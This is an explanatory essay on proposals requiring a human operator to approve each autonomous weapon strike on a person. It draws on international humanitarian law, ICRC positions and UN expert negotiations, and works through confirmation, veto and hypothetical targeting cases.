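# Requiring human confirmation before autonomous weapons engage individual people

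## What the proposal asks, and the law it serves

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed for decades, and include landmines and some of the defences that warships carry against incoming missiles. Some governments, lawyers and humanitarian bodies would let these weapons attack objects such as missiles, vehicles and radars, within limits, but would require a human operator to approve any strike on a person.

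Confirmation means that the operator actively approves the strike. If the operator does nothing, the weapon does not strike. The rule applies when a person is the target. It does not cover people killed because they were in or next to a vehicle that a weapon attacked.

### How a strike proceeds

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the "kill chain". According to an October 2026 overview in Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry uses the term for everything from finding and tracking a target to choosing a means of engagement and assessing the result. One common version has five steps: find, identify, select, engage and assess.

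Suppose a drone is flying along a tree line. Its heat sensor picks up something warm that moves (find). An operator, or software, works out whether it is a deer, a farmer or an enemy soldier (identify). The operator or software then chooses this soldier, out of everything in view, as the target (select), and the drone drops a grenade or flies into him (engage). Afterwards the operator checks what the strike did and considers whether to strike again (assess). Assessment deserves more attention than it usually gets, because anyone who survived the first strike may well be wounded, and the law treats many wounded soldiers differently.

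Software can help carry out an attack without making the weapon autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, bases its definition of autonomous weapons on selecting and engaging targets. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that a human has already chosen. It also excludes computer tools that recommend targets to a human.

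An autonomous weapon selects and strikes a target when its sensors detect a match with a target profile, which is a set of characteristics such as shape, heat or radar signature, speed, or direction of travel. The people who launched the weapon therefore do not choose which person or object will trigger a strike, and probably do not know exactly when or where that will happen.

Military writers describe the human's role with stock phrases. With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits until an operator has selected or approved the target. Ukraine's defence ministry says the country's newer interceptor drones work this way, with the operator picking out an incoming Shahed-type drone and giving the command before the interceptor guides itself to the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons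 unit, told the news agency AFP that soldiers oversee naval missile defence in this way but do not approve each strike, because the incoming missile is too fast (*Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Head Topics). "Out of the loop" means that nobody intervenes after activation, as with a buried mine.

These phrases are useful, but Outlook India rightly cautions that they are not agreed legal categories, and that the real degree of control depends on how a system is built and used. For attacks on people, the proposal requires a human in the loop, so a strike cannot go ahead until an operator confirms it. An operator on the loop has only a veto, so the strike goes ahead if the operator is too distracted or overloaded to use it, or is cut off by jamming.

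### Whom an attacker may target

The proposal serves international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article numbers below refer to the ICRC's text of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants. Combatants are the members of the armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains. They have the right to fight, and in return the enemy may attack them even when they are not fighting, so a soldier asleep in his barracks is ordinarily a lawful target.

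Civilians are not lawful targets "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" (Article 51). An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one (Article 50). The ICRC's casebook also lists "fighters" as lawful targets, since many wars involve armed groups that are not state armies.

Whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on facts that no camera records, such as motive. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he means to sell them for his own profit, but if he is stealing them to help the other side, he is taking a direct part and is a lawful target for as long as that lasts.

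Article 41 then removes some people from the class of lawful targets. It bars attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Because of the word "should", a drone crew that never looked properly cannot plead ignorance if a crew doing its job would have seen that a man had given up. But the standard also depends on the circumstances, so the protection is limited by the attacker's means of recognising who is entitled to it. If nobody in the crew's position could have known that the man had given up, the crew has not broken Article 41 by killing him.

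A person can be hors de combat in any of these ways:

- He is in the power of the enemy. The plain case is a prisoner.
- He clearly expresses an intention to surrender. The law prescribes no single way of doing this, and states disagree even about the white flag: the ICRC counts Belgium and France among those that take it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that take it as an offer to negotiate.
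- He is unconscious, or wounds or sickness have otherwise incapacitated him, and he therefore cannot defend himself. The "therefore" carries weight. A soldier with a bullet in his leg who keeps firing is still a lawful target.

Each protection in Article 41 applies only if the person "abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape". A prisoner who tries to escape loses that protection, as does a wounded man who reaches for his rifle. A person can therefore gain or lose protection more than once in the same engagement.

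Two neighbouring articles give related protections. Article 42 forbids attacks on a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress, though not on airborne troops. If he lands in enemy-controlled territory, he must get a chance to surrender before being attacked, unless he is evidently engaging in a hostile act. Article 40 forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC thinks that using weapons against people when those weapons cannot recognise surrender or helplessness, especially in swarms, "may" breach Article 40, depending on the circumstances and the manner of use.

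The ban on attacking people who are hors de combat also appears in the ICRC's study of customary international law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a given treaty.

### The duty to check, and the duty to stop

Articles 41 and 51 establish who is protected, and Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take to respect that protection. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object, that it has no special protection, and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking it. The last requirement covers the surrendering and the wounded, since Article 41 prohibits attacking them. "Feasible" means practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including military considerations.

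Even after deciding to strike, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out that the target is civilian or has special protection, or that the strike would probably do excessive harm to civilians. The ICRC infers from this that advance instructions are not enough on their own, and that commanders should keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

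It also argues that an army cannot use its choice of an autonomous weapon to excuse a missing precaution. If another weapon would have let a human step in before the strike, and so reduced the harm to civilians, the law may already require the army to use that weapon. On this reading, current law contains a limited form of the proposal. It is limited because most of Article 57 concerns harm to civilians. The cancellation clause does not mention people hors de combat by name, and a soldier who drops his rifle after launch has to rely mainly on Article 41.

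All these duties fall on human beings. In the ICRC's view, commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment whatever technical tasks a machine performs. With an autonomous weapon, they can only make this judgment before they activate it. They have to satisfy themselves that every strike it might carry out will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon is active. The ICRC concludes that the "attack", in the legal sense, begins at activation, but acknowledges that others disagree. The main legal effect of a confirmation rule would be to move the human judgment from activation to the moment when a particular person is on the screen.

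### Why people are a special case

Judging a target in advance works tolerably well if the facts will not change before the strike. A military radar that is a military objective when the operator launches the weapon will almost certainly still be one twenty minutes later. But an enemy soldier can surrender or be incapacitated by shrapnel, and the ICRC notes that a person's status may change "within seconds" from lawful target to protected.

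Signs of surrender or injury are also hard to write down as a target profile. A soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder a weapon and fire. A badly wounded man might lie still, wave his arms in pain, or crawl towards the enemy's lines because the medics are there. The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

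One could object that this argument would also rule out artillery, since a gun crew that shells a trench doesn't know who in it has just given up, and nobody proposes to ban artillery on that account. The ICRC answers that the problem does not arise, or arises less, when the user applies force to a specific target at a specific time and place. The gunners at least know which trench they are shelling and when the shells will land, and they can stop if an observer sees a white flag. That seems right, but it means that the case against autonomy depends on how long the weapon operates and how much ground it covers, as well as on whether its targets are human.

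The line between people and objects is also less clear than the radar example suggests. A hotel is a military objective while troops are staying in it, and so is a civilian truck while it carries soldiers to the front. A weapon set to attack trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. For this reason the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Even then, the surroundings can matter. Gisel worries that a radar targeted by an autonomous weapon may sit on infrastructure that civilians also use.

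### What armies do now, and what is changing

The proposal would allow most current uses of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's paper describes these weapons as generally used only against military objects, such as missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Most operate where there are no civilians, or where the military has put up barriers or taken other steps to keep them out. Many are fixed in place. A human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The examples are close-in weapon systems, which shoot down missiles at short range, and active protection systems, which protect vehicles in a similar way.

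This is a general description that doesn't count systems or countries, and for the supervised defensive weapons the ICRC cites a working paper from 2015. More detailed evidence is hard to find because armies publish little about how they set these weapons up. Operators can veto an attack by cancelling or suspending it, but they don't have to confirm it first. A confirmation rule for attacks on people would therefore require more than armies now do against missiles.

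Mines are the main exception. They are crude autonomous weapons that armies have used with far fewer restrictions, and they did enough harm that most states agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off.

The ICRC lists several trends that could weaken the current limits: the rapid spread of AI in targeting, the development of swarms, growing autonomy in weapons generally, and a widening range of targets and situations. The last includes offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to attack. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian report, cites the Israeli army's use of AI to compile target lists in Gaza, and drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine on which AI takes control for the final approach. Neither is necessarily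 an autonomous weapon. The Israeli military maintains that analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. In both cases a human may well have approved something, but it is hard to know how meaningful that approval was.

Jamming also encourages autonomy, because a drone that has lost its radio link can carry on only if its software can work without the operator. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. According to Outlook India's summary of a New York Times investigation, the operators directed the drone towards the station and software on board then picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from the wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed the account. If it is correct, the software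 targeted an object, so a rule requiring human confirmation for strikes on people would not have applied, even though people died. Other restrictions would have had to prevent the strike.

No treaty yet contains the rule. The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people at all, and the United States relies on a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states have discussed the subject for over a decade, met in Geneva to decide what to do next. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.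 The parties did agree to give government experts a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

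## What counts as confirming a strike

The government experts who will draft the new instrument adopted a working description of an autonomous weapon on 4 September 2026, after two years in which they dropped the word "identify" from their drafts and then put it back. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the description covers any combination of weapons and other technology that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by the human operating it. A rule that requires human approval also needs to define what the human has to do, since almost every weapon involves somebody pressing something at some stage.

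Whether an operator's act confirms a strike, and how much the confirmation is worth, depends on what they affirm, about whom, when, and with what authority, and on what happens if they do nothing.

### What an approval consists of

An operator might press a button to confirm that a warm shape is a person, that the person is an enemy soldier, or that the weapon should strike him. Only the last confirmation approves a strike. Official definitions blur the difference. Heather Roff, a researcher interviewed by the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody really knows whether "select" in the US definition of an autonomous weapon means more than "detect".

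The law helps define what an operator's confirmation should cover. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, determines the target's legal status, and makes sure that this is the person or object the weapon will hit. Sari calls the final task "individuation". Sensors and software can do much of the gathering and assessing, but an operator who confirms a strike has to answer for the judgment that this person is a lawful target and is the one the weapon will hit.

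An operator may approve a strike on one person, a group, everyone in an area, or the names on a list. Just before the UN experts adopted their report, their chair said that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. A weapon that picks its own targets within a class remains autonomous. The same distinction works for confirmation. An operator can approve a strike on a squad he is watching, but he cannot confirm strikes on "soldiers" as a class. Approving a squad still gives less protection than approving its members separately, because one of them may be surrendering.

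The experts disagreed about timing. One delegation, unnamed in a United Nations transcript, objected to adding words about "the moment of engagement" to the description of autonomous weapons. It argued that what matters is who determines the target, and that once the attackers have done so, a human has already made the critical judgment. This is a fair point about whether a weapon is autonomous, but a poor guide to whether an approval protects anyone, since a soldier who was a lawful target when a human approved the strike may be unconscious five minutes later and no longer a lawful target.

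The person approving a strike must also have the authority to decide whether it goes ahead. A technician who clicks to acknowledge an alert has not approved a strike, and neither has an operator whose orders forbid refusing one.

Finally, if the operator does nothing, the weapon must not strike.

An act counts as confirmation only if it approves a strike on particular people, the person giving it is free to refuse, and the weapon does not strike without it. Confirmations that meet these three requirements are graded by how many people they cover and how long before the strike they were given. The highest grade is approval of a strike on one person whom the operator watches until the moment of the strike. Approval ranks lower if it covers a larger group or people the operator last saw some time ago.

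### Consent, veto and activation

Confirmation means the weapon fires only if an operator consents, whereas a veto means it fires unless an operator objects. Suppose two operators each see a man in a red box, a button and a ten-second countdown. The first operator must press the button to fire, while the second must press it to cancel the strike. If both look away until the countdown ends, the second man is killed and the first is not, because only the second weapon fires without an operator's action.

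US policy distinguishes between being able to veto a strike and confirming it. Its 2012 definitions class a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human input, even if operators can override it. Gregory Allen quotes these definitions in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

Neither a consent rule nor a veto is right for every weapon. A veto suits a ship's missile defences, which have no time to wait for approval. When the target is a man in a field and the operator doesn't respond, a consent rule usually means that an enemy soldier lives a little longer, although he may go on to kill someone. Under a veto, the weapon fires, and the man may die because the operator wasn't paying attention.

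Activating a weapon differs from both, because whoever switches it on accepts a target profile rather than a particular target. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the same UN experts, explicitly stated that a weapon can still be autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets.

Humans choose the category of target for the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, but the drone selects the individual radar. Humans decide that active enemy radars are military objectives, compile a library of their signals, and set how close a match the weapon needs. The drone then circles, compares the signals it detects with the library, and dives on a match. It breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. If the library described people instead, humans would still have judged only the category, and nobody would have confirmed anything about the particular person killed.

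For this reason Sari rejects the ICRC's view that users must complete their legal judgments before activation. He argues that "there is nothing yet to classify" at that point, so the duty to verify a specific target must continue after activation. He concludes that software may perform part of the duty, as long as a human remains answerable for it. His premise can also support the opposite conclusion for attacks on people. If the individual must be checked after activation, a rule can require a human to do it. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, comes close to this position in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, arguing that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

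### Five cases

The following cases are hypothetical, though some resemble weapons that armies already have. Real attacks are harder to classify because public information often does not show how much humans were involved (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

#### A border gun that waits for a guard

A gun on a border fence detects someone in a forbidden strip, turns its camera on him and sends the picture to a guard. It fires only if the guard presses a button. This is the highest grade of confirmation because the guard is looking at one person, decides seconds before the shot, and can spare him by doing nothing.

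Human confirmation does not make the shot lawful. The person may be a smuggler or a refugee, and outside armed conflict, human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, as the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out.

The gun may also have a switch that lets it fire on its own. With the switch off, the guard still confirms each shot, but the gun would probably count as autonomous under the UN experts' description, because their chair put on record that classification depends on capability rather than purpose. Similarly, many existing weapons fit more than one US definition, depending on their operating mode, according to the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*. The term "confirmed" therefore describes a strike more accurately than a weapon.

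#### A drone that loses its link after lock-on

A strike also counts as confirmed when a drone operator sees a man on camera, marks him and orders the attack, even if jamming then cuts the link and software steers the drone into him. The operator chose the man, and the software only carries out that choice. The 2012 US definitions class such a weapon as semi-autonomous, because it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and they expressly allow software to guide it to those targets. The Council on Foreign Relations takes the same view of loitering munitions that wait for a good moment to strike a target whom a person has designated.

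The grade is lower than the guard's because nobody can withdraw the approval after the link drops, and it may expire before the drone arrives. The approval also covers only the man the operator marked. If he crosses paths with another man and the software follows the wrong one, nobody has approved the resulting strike. The approval step has not protected the second man, although an army could reasonably call the strike an accident, like a shot that misses.

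#### A munition sent to find "persons" in a box on the map

A commander draws a rectangle on a map, sets the target profile to "persons" and launches a loitering munition, which circles until its sensors detect a match and then attacks. Launching the weapon does not count as confirming the strike, because the commander has chosen only a class of targets, an area and a time, and the weapon selects the individual.

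The commander may have excellent reasons to think that everyone in the target area is an enemy soldier, for example if his troops have watched that stretch of trench all week. Those reasons might make the attack lawful, as they might for a mortar attack, but they concern the area as a whole. He can't tell from them whether the man the munition eventually finds will be firing a machine gun or too badly wounded to fight.

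#### One click for thirty targets

If an operator clicks once and a swarm of drones attacks thirty people, whether he has confirmed these strikes depends on what he knew and considered before clicking.

A single click can confirm strikes on thirty people if the operator has looked at each of them and is approving those particular people, though this is a weaker form of confirmation than thirty separate approvals. A click that authorises the swarm to find and attack up to thirty people only activates it, with a limit on the number of deaths. The operator must also be able to remove individuals from the group. Otherwise, if he notices that one man is surrendering, he can only call off all thirty strikes or let the strike on that man go ahead with the rest.

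The difficult case is in between. Software draws boxes around thirty people scattered across a village, and the operator glances at the screen and clicks. The software assembled this group, and the operator has not determined it in the chair's sense, though a literal reader might call the click confirmation because it is a positive act and the targets are particular people. Spending even five seconds on each person would take two and a half minutes. If the operator clicks after ten seconds, he can't have formed a view about most of them, and the strikes on people he did not examine should not count as confirmed.

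#### An officer who approves names on a list

The Israeli army reportedly used AI to compile target lists in Gaza. This raises the case in which software analyses phone records and other data to list suspected fighters, and an officer reads the entries and approves some for attack.

The software here only recommends targets, so it is a decision-support system and not a weapon under the definitions in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The officer who approves a target may catch a case of mistaken identity or decide that the evidence against someone is too weak. But his approval may come days before the attack, and he cannot tell from a file whether the person will be wounded or surrendering by then.

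NATO's targeting process, as the Lieber Institute article describes it, already separates these decisions. Staff first validate that a target is lawful. Immediately before the attack, operators must positively identify the person or object as that target. Approving a name belongs to the earlier stage, so it does not by itself confirm the strike. If a drone crew later finds the named man, looks at him and decides to fire, that crew confirms it.

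Suppose an operator selects a man from a target list and sends a drone with facial recognition to find him, and no human checks again before it attacks. An army could argue that the drone is semi-autonomous because the operator selected the individual. Others would answer that the drone itself picks out the person to attack. Under either label, nobody has confirmed that the man the drone has found is the man on the list, or that he is still fighting.

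### A weapon that needs approval is not autonomous

The US, ICRC and UN all define autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without human intervention. A weapon that cannot strike a person until an operator approves a strike on that person lacks this ability where people are concerned, though it may still attack radars or other drones autonomously. Read literally, the demand that autonomous weapons obtain approval before striking people is slightly confused, because weapons that need approval are not acting autonomously in those strikes.

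The rule makes better sense as two rules: a ban on autonomous attacks on people, and a standard for what counts as an approval. Each would leave a large gap without the other. Under the ban alone, an army could add a button, tell its operators to press it whenever it lights up, and declare that the weapon is no longer autonomous. A UN draft of July 2024 addressed this by also counting as autonomous any weapon that needs "only nominal human input after activation". In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed the clause as a guard against loopholes, but the draft of December 2025 no longer contained it. The standard alone would not cover the munition that searches its rectangle for targets, because nobody claims to have approved a particular strike.

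The ICRC's August 2026 working paper offers wording for the ban. That wording would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It goes further than a confirmation rule in covering a border gun built to fire at people by itself, even if its owner promised to leave the automatic setting off. A confirmation rule would apply only when someone turned that setting on. The ICRC's wording sets no standard for human approval, because it doesn't cover weapons that truly wait for approval.

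### How confirmation differs from "meaningful human control"

Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control", while diplomats have tended to write "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for a ban on weapons that inherently lack such control, and treats what that control involves as more important than what it is called.

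Defina cites three kinds of human control from a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Armies can put limits on the weapon, such as on its targets, range and running time. They can control its surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians away. They can also let users supervise it and intervene. The measures in the UN draft of December 2025 similarly included a responsible chain of command, limits on the number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. None of them required an operator to approve each target.

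Confirming each strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control over a weapon. The crew of a missile-defence battery may have meaningful control without confirming any shot if they understand how the system works, have cleared the airspace and can switch it off. An operator who confirms every strike may still lack meaningful control if the image is blurred and he has no idea why the software has marked the man in it.

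Meaningful control also covers what surrounds the approval, including testing, training and whether the weapon behaves predictably. Confirmation requires an identifiable person to act before a particular strike can happen. It is narrower but much easier to check, which matters because states can endorse "meaningful control" while meaning very different things by it. The final UN report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but it dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that language about human control creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Sari would leave the concept open if the experts cannot agree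 on the detail, because a bad definition could mislead the states that later apply it.

The phrase in the Pentagon's directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", gives commanders still more discretion. It applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the appropriate level can be a decision to deploy a weapon that then attacks without further approval. American officers have misread this. Allen quotes a colonel working on defences against drones who said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise each engagement, and a four-star general who thought that attacks on people, at least, needed a human in the decision. According to Allen, no Pentagon policy contained any such requirement. The phrase's flexibility is useful when a ship is under attack, and its wording is a reminder that judgment matters well before anyone fires. A confirmation rule would set a minimum for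 strikes on people by requiring at least one human decision about those people before the weapon hits them.

### Five conditions for protection

The case for confirmation as a protection is simple. A human can recognise a surrender that a target profile would miss, so making the weapon wait for a human will save the soldier who is surrendering. For that to work, all of the following must be true:

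1. The operator can see the person's status. A picture that shows a man but not his raised hands is not enough.
2. The operator has time to judge it.
3. The operator judges independently of the machine, and does not simply accept the label that the software has put on the man.
4. The operator refuses when refusal is due. Someone may see the white flag perfectly well and approve the strike anyway, out of anger or because a superior wants it.
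5. The judgment still holds at impact. If the man drops his rifle after the operator has approved the strike, a correct decision no longer protects him.

Suppose each of the five conditions holds nine times in ten when those before it hold. All five then hold in only about 59 per cent of cases (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). These figures are invented, but they show how approval could fail often even if every part of it worked fairly well. Approval also can't work more often than its weakest condition holds. If operators could recognise a surrender in only one case in five, confirmation could reliably protect at most one surrendering soldier in five, no matter how conscientious the operators were or how much time they had.

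## Why people are treated differently from objects: the ICRC's 2021 position

The ICRC does not ask for a confirmation rule. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would still let armies kill people with weapons that wait for an operator's approval, however well or badly the operator judges. The ICRC recommended this on 12 May 2021, as part of a package that it repeated to the UN experts that August. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) contains three recommendations:

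- Ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or manner of use stops people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects.
- Ban autonomous weapons that armies design or use to apply force directly to people, as opposed to objects.
- Restrict all other autonomous weapons. States should limit the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and limit how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates. They should also keep these weapons away from civilians and require human supervision, so that someone can step in and switch the weapon off in time.

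The ICRC has since explained that weapons can be unpredictable because some software may keep changing after launch, so the weapon strikes in circumstances its user did not foresee, and because complex swarms can behave in ways that nobody planned. The ICRC compares using a weapon to "blind firing" when the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has no exception for supervised weapons. The ICRC asks for supervision with the power to intervene, which amounts to a veto, only where autonomous weapons attack objects. Giving a soldier a stop button for a drone that targets people would therefore not satisfy the ban. An army could comply by making the drone wait for approval before attacking a person, because the attack would then no longer be autonomous.

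The ban therefore leaves many ways of killing people to the ordinary rules of war. A drone pilot may fly a grenade into an enemy soldier, an operator may select a man on a screen and let software steer the drone to him, and an officer may use software that recommends people to attack. Autonomous weapons may also attack tanks with people inside, within the limits on targets and places.

The ICRC argued in 2021 that its proposals matched what armies already did, so accepting them should have required little change. If armies start using autonomous weapons more widely, as the ICRC fears, it can no longer make that argument, so it has good reason to want the ban soon.

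### How the ICRC restated its case

In its 2021 statement, the ICRC gave humanitarian, legal and ethical reasons for new rules. It singled out human targets in its ethical argument, calling the concerns "especially acute" when autonomous weapons target people directly.

The position paper of October 2025 keeps the ban but argues for it on legal grounds, treating ethics as beyond its scope. This was probably sensible, since governments can disagree about dignity indefinitely but nearly all accept that soldiers may not shoot someone who has surrendered.

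The March 2026 edition adds an executive summary and editorial changes. The ICRC writes in the summary that a new instrument "must" prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans. Its restrictions on other autonomous weapons now include self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary, which the 2021 statement did not mention.

The ICRC also argues that some of the most effective bans came before armies had widely developed and used the weapon. It cites the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration, which outlawed certain exploding bullets, and the protocol against blinding lasers. These examples show that states can agree on a ban in advance, but not that they will do so for a weapon that several major powers want.

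### The argument from law

The legal case runs roughly as follows:

1. An attacker may strike a person only if that person is a lawful target at the time.
2. Whether he is a lawful target depends on his conduct, his intentions and the circumstances, and the answer can change within seconds.
3. A human must judge whether the strike is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon has to do this before activation, for every strike that the weapon might carry out.
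4. The user cannot reliably judge people who have not yet come into view, and no target profile can capture all the signs that someone is protected.
5. Using autonomous weapons against people therefore carries a serious risk of unlawful killing.

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal classification "will likely remain stable" between activation and strike. It thinks this test is "difficult if not impossible" to meet when the targets are people, because their movements and behaviour vary endlessly.

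Sari disputes the third premise because he thinks the duty to verify a target continues after activation. Whether the fourth holds depends on where the army uses the weapon. A commander whose troops have watched a trench all week knows far more about the people the weapon will detect than a commander who sends it into a town.

The ICRC claims only a significant risk of unlawful attacks, not that every autonomous attack on a person would be unlawful, so a complete ban would forbid some lawful attacks to prevent unlawful ones. That can be worthwhile, because a simple rule is easier for soldiers to follow and for outsiders to check than a standard that varies with the circumstances. But adopting a ban is a policy choice that the ICRC's premises alone do not settle.

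A harder challenge is that machines might make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it need not fear for its life. Russia made a similar claim in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Russian delegate saw "big advantages" in autonomous weapons that could reduce harm, but gave no figures.

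Suppose software alone would wrongly strike 2 in every 100 surrendering soldiers it encountered, and operators alone would strike 10. These numbers are made up, but if the real ones were similar, replacing the software with operators would kill 8 more people in every 100.

An army could require both the software and the operator to approve each strike, rather than choosing between them. A surrendering soldier would then be killed only if both failed to recognise the surrender. If the software misses 2% of surrenders and the operator misses 10%, this would happen in at most 2% of cases, even if the operator always copied the software, and in 0.2% if their mistakes were independent (0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002). Strikes would be slower, and the army would miss some lawful targets. But software that recognises surrender well is useful for stopping strikes, and its accuracy does not by itself justify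 letting it start them.

The reply works only while an operator is available to decide. If an army could attack only with software acting alone or with artillery, the software might do better than the artillery. The ICRC has given reasons for its claim that only humans can reliably assess the context of a surrender, but the claim could also become outdated because it is partly a prediction about what sensors and software will be able to do.

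### The argument from dignity

The ethical argument would apply even if the machine never made a mistake:

1. Before killing a person, someone should consider him as a person and decide to kill him.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, nobody has done this. The user chose a type of target, and software matched sensor readings to it.
3. Killing him this way therefore wrongs him, even if he was a lawful target whom any soldier would have shot.

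Several writers have made versions of this argument. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines lack morality and mortality, and should not hold the power of life and death over humans. The philosopher Peter Asaro compares killing with justice in the courts and thinks both require human judgment. Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, argues that people owe even their enemies a kind of respect, and that sending a machine to kill them denies them that respect.

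In the notes to its position paper, the ICRC (2021) quotes its 2018 report, which raises ethical concerns about the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of moral responsibility and the loss of human dignity. The ICRC thought that together these concerns might rule out using autonomous weapons against people, and even limit their use against objects where lives are at risk.

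An obvious objection is that the way a weapon selects people does no additional harm to those it kills. A soldier killed in his sleep by a shell loses as much as one killed by an autonomous drone, and neither knew how the weapon found him. If asked beforehand, either would probably have preferred the weapon less likely to kill him by mistake.

One possible answer is that a process can wrong someone without making the result worse for him. If a court convicts an accused thief by tossing a coin, and he happens to be guilty, he gets the sentence he deserves, but the court has still wronged him because nobody considered his case.

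But soldiers do not get trials before they are attacked, and the law allows an enemy to kill a reluctant conscript in his bunk without asking whether he has ever fired a shot. The attacker has to consider much less about him as an individual, mainly whether he has surrendered or can no longer defend himself. The dignity argument is therefore most convincing for a soldier who has his hands up and needs somebody to see him and accept his surrender, and weaker for one charging with a rifle.

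Artillery is another difficulty for the argument, because gunners do not consider each person in a trench either. Defenders can reply that the gunners at least decided to fire on the people in that trench, but a commander who sends an autonomous munition there has decided almost the same thing. This makes it hard to use the argument to condemn the autonomous munition while excusing artillery.

The objection about mistakes also applies to the argument from dignity. If autonomous weapons killed fewer surrendering soldiers than humans did, a strict defender of dignity would have to accept more deaths so that a human could make each decision. I do not think dignity alone can justify those deaths.

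### Where people end and objects begin

The ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank, even though it usually has three or four people inside, because a tank's legal status is relatively stable. A tank is a military objective by nature, so a commander can judge in advance, with some confidence, that it is a lawful target, and few civilian vehicles look like one. The ICRC claims only that the risk is lower than with other targets. A crew might try to surrender by stopping, turning the gun away and waving a cloth from the hatch, and a weapon that matches the tank's shape and heat would not detect this.

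The dignity argument does not support this distinction between people and objects nearly as well. A sensor match also triggers the attack that kills a tank's crew, so anyone who relies on dignity alone should probably want to protect the crew too. In a 2020 study that the ICRC quotes in the same notes, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute accept that the ethical concerns could extend to military aircraft, vehicles and buildings with people in them.

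Suppose the first strike sets the tank on fire and the crew climb out. Unlike a pilot parachuting from a stricken aircraft, they have no automatic protection, but some may be badly burned and others may want to surrender. The ban would stop a weapon from switching its aim to them. However, a second weapon could still hit the tank because the burning hull matches the target profile. The ICRC's limits on the scale of use could prevent this if a treaty allowed only one strike per vehicle until a human had looked again.

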